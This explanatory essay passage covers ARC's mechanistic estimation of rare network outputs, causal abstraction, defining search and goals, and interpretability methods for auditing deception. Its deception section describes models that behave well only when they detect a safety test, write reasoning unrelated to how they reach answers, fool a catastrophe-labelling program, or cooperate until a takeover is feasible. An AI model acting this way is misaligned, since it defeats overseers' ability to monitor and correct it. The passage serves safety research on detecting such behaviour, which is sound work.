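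For example, suppose an AND gate receives two intermediate results, each of which is 1 on half of all inputs. If we assume they are independent, we estimate that the gate outputs 1 on a quarter of inputs. If we learn that both results are copies of x1, we raise the estimate to one half. If we learn instead that one is x1 and the other is NOT x1, we lower it to zero. A valid proof never needs this kind of revision, but a heuristic argument can give a useful estimate where no short proof exists, without the worst-case assumptions that made compact proofs so loose.

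ARC has since adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this matters for alignment. Suppose a program labels a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. Developers could then train the model to make catastrophes less likely, but they would need to know the probability of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10^−18, and random sampling would need about 10^18 runs to find a single case. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

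The belief behind this work is what ARC calls the matching sampling principle. For every network, there should be an explanation, about as long as the list of weights or shorter, from which an algorithm can estimate the average output with

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² · (variance of the output)

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. Sampling achieves the same accuracy in the same time. As it stands, an explanation could meet this requirement by simply stating the average. ARC therefore requires the same explanation to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, not just one.

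The estimate must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it has to follow from the network's structure. ARC has not formally defined the term. Suppose an explanation gives no reason for the output to differ from 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs that the algorithm checks. A sampling method would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic method should use 1 for those 100 inputs and assume 0 for all the others, because the explanation gives no reason to expect the same output on them.

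People do not have to understand the explanation, which ARC expects could be as large and unreadable as the network. ARC differs here from most interpretability researchers, who look for a partial understanding that people can follow.

We can calculate a structural estimate for the counting network by hand. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 2. Standard formulas give an average of 0.564 for h1 = relu(x1 + x2) and 0.200 for h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1). The average output is therefore 0.564 − 2·0.200, or about 0.165. Random sampling would need roughly 170,000 runs to reduce the typical error to 0.001.

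This estimate is exact except for rounding, because each hidden unit receives a sum that follows a bell curve. In a deeper network, later units receive combinations of relu outputs, which do not follow a bell curve. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. All higher cumulants are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from it. The algorithm starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer, keeping only those up to a chosen order. Keeping higher orders gives better estimates but takes more computation.

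In Jenner's terms, this is a leaky abstraction of a distribution over activations. The abstraction map keeps a few cumulants, and the abstract step calculates the next layer's cumulants from them. The abstraction is leaky because the next layer also depends on the higher cumulants that the map discards.

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on plain feed-forward networks with random weights. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε in a network with n units per layer. They prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε² if ε is small enough and the activation functions are polynomials. In experiments on relu networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their algorithms did better than sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event they were estimating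 became rarer, which matters because catastrophes are rare.

However, random weights contain no learned mechanisms. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with the work on trained networks still to be done. ARC hopes to build up an explanation of a network as it trains, using no more compute than the training itself. It reports some progress on trained networks with two layers, but these are much simpler than a language model.

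An earlier attempt on trained transformers gives less reason for optimism. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular rare token. Extrapolating from the model's activations worked better than plain sampling, but importance sampling worked better still. Importance sampling still runs the model on examples, but it chooses inputs that make the rare token more likely and then corrects for that choice.

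The plan also needs a mathematical description of the inputs and of what counts as a catastrophe. Wu and colleagues suggest board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where such descriptions exist. Conversations with the public are much harder to describe this way. ARC acknowledges that a capable model might fool the program that labels catastrophes, in which case an accurate estimate of the program's labels would be falsely reassuring.

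### Giving exact meaning to "search" and "goal"

Arguments about advanced AI often depend on whether a system searches through possible plans or pursues a goal, but neither idea has an agreed, exact definition. *Research agenda* suggests that search and goal pursuit are abstractions of computations, so a theory of abstraction might also define them.

Suppose a program scores a list of moves and plays the best one. Its abstract state could consist of the moves it has not yet examined and the best move so far. The abstract step examines one more move and keeps it if it scores higher than the best so far. On this approach, a network "searches" if a simple map turns its memory states into abstract states like these and the consistency condition holds. A table that stores the best move for every position could play identically without searching, because it never has two moves to compare.

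This definition captures something that a behavioural one would miss, but it has gaps. There are many search algorithms, so the definition would need a family of abstract computations, and somebody would have to decide which computations belong to the family. The map also has to be restricted, because Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that under an unrestricted map, a network that does no searching could count as performing a search. Goals are harder to define than search, because saying that a system pursues a goal usually means saying something about how it would respond to obstacles. The definition would therefore have to cover the system's surroundings as well as its memory.

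Jenner treated such definitions as a possible side benefit. He thought that anyone who mainly wanted to define search should work on that directly instead of waiting for a general theory. He later did some work of this kind, publishing evidence with co-authors in 2024 that a chess-playing network had learned to look ahead, meaning that it represents later moves while choosing the next one. Looking ahead along one line of play is part of search, but a full search also compares alternatives.

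### Looking for deception

An auditor who wants to know whether a model is deceptive can start with its written reasoning, the text that many language models produce before they answer. This text is convenient to use, but it is still an output, and a model could write one justification and reach its answer in another way. Evidence from inside the model therefore matters more as written reasoning becomes less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) is a recent reference on this problem.

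Causal abstraction suggests a way for an auditor to check a suspicion that a model behaves well only when it detects a safety test. The suspected algorithm has a variable for "this is a test" and chooses its answer accordingly. If the auditor finds activations that carry this variable, they can replace its value with the one from an ordinary conversation and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then gives a harmful answer, that is evidence for the suspected mechanism, even if the model's written output never mentioned the test. If nothing changes, the suspicion may be wrong, or the auditor may have changed the wrong activations.

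An auditor could use a coarse description to decide where to look. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) have proposed that language models have a global workspace. The term comes from a theory of human consciousness, in which a small shared store makes its contents available to many specialised processes. An auditor could ignore all activations outside such a workspace and compare its contents with what the model wrote. This would take far less work than tracing every circuit, but the abstraction would be leaky because it would omit any process that affected the answer without passing through the workspace.

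A description can also be too coarse to reveal deception. A model might cooperate during training only because it does not yet have a chance to take control. "The model does what serves its own goals" explains both this cooperation and a later takeover attempt, so a detector based on that description would not flag the attempt. A finer description would include the model's estimate of whether it could succeed. That estimate would change before a takeover attempt, and a detector might notice the change. Choosing the right level of detail therefore requires guessing what kind of deception to expect.

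### Whether to start from theory, full understanding or practical problems

Jenner gave two main reasons for studying computations in general instead of only neural networks. A framework that has to fit many kinds of program can be tested on more examples, which may make it easier to find. An AI system may also consist of several networks connected by ordinary software, and a theory of transformers alone would not cover such a system. He answered the objection that the problem was too philosophical by saying that people had successfully formalised other vague ideas, such as information and causality.

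He also listed reasons why the agenda might fail. There may be little to say about abstractions that holds for such a large class of computations, or the concept may be too messy for a neat theory. Even a good theory might not help if nobody can find the abstractions efficiently in the cases that matter. He noted that his agenda belonged to a cluster of similar approaches that was already somewhat crowded, so an entirely different idea might be worth more.

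Late in 2025, Neel Nanda and other interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind argued for a "pragmatic" approach. They recommended starting from a concrete safety problem, trying simple methods first and measuring progress on test tasks. Their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Leo Gao, who worked on sparse transformers at OpenAI, defended that more ambitious goal. He argued that understanding the mechanism is particularly valuable when competing explanations, such as honesty and scheming, predict the same outward behaviour.

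Research on anomaly detection gives each side some support. EleutherAI's more mechanistic features did no better overall than a simple distance between activations, and the researchers learned this only because they used a benchmark and baselines, as the pragmatic approach recommends. But activation-based detectors struggled with the software-engineer trigger, while a method based on a theory of how inputs share weights handled it well. That method did not require reverse-engineering the model, so its success is not evidence that complete understanding is feasible.

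ARC does not fit neatly on either side. It aims for a full explanation, which makes it more ambitious than most interpretability research, but it does not require people to understand the result. It also judges its methods by their error for a given amount of computation. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet and plans to use mechanistic explanations to detect and address misalignment.

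### What became of Jenner's agenda

Jenner moved from general theory towards experiments. In June 2023, a few months after he published the agenda, he and two co-authors compared causal scrubbing, causal abstraction and related tests. By then he had lost confidence in minimal abstractions and was thinking mostly about mechanistic anomaly detection.

By April 2024, Jenner was working on detection with several collaborators. The group still considered causal abstractions a reasonable way to define "mechanism". They thought that heuristic arguments were probably more general, but that researchers could already use causal abstractions on large networks. Their list of projects also included simpler detectors, attacks on detectors and better benchmarks, and they expected progress to come from ordinary machine-learning experiments. Jenner later joined Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team.
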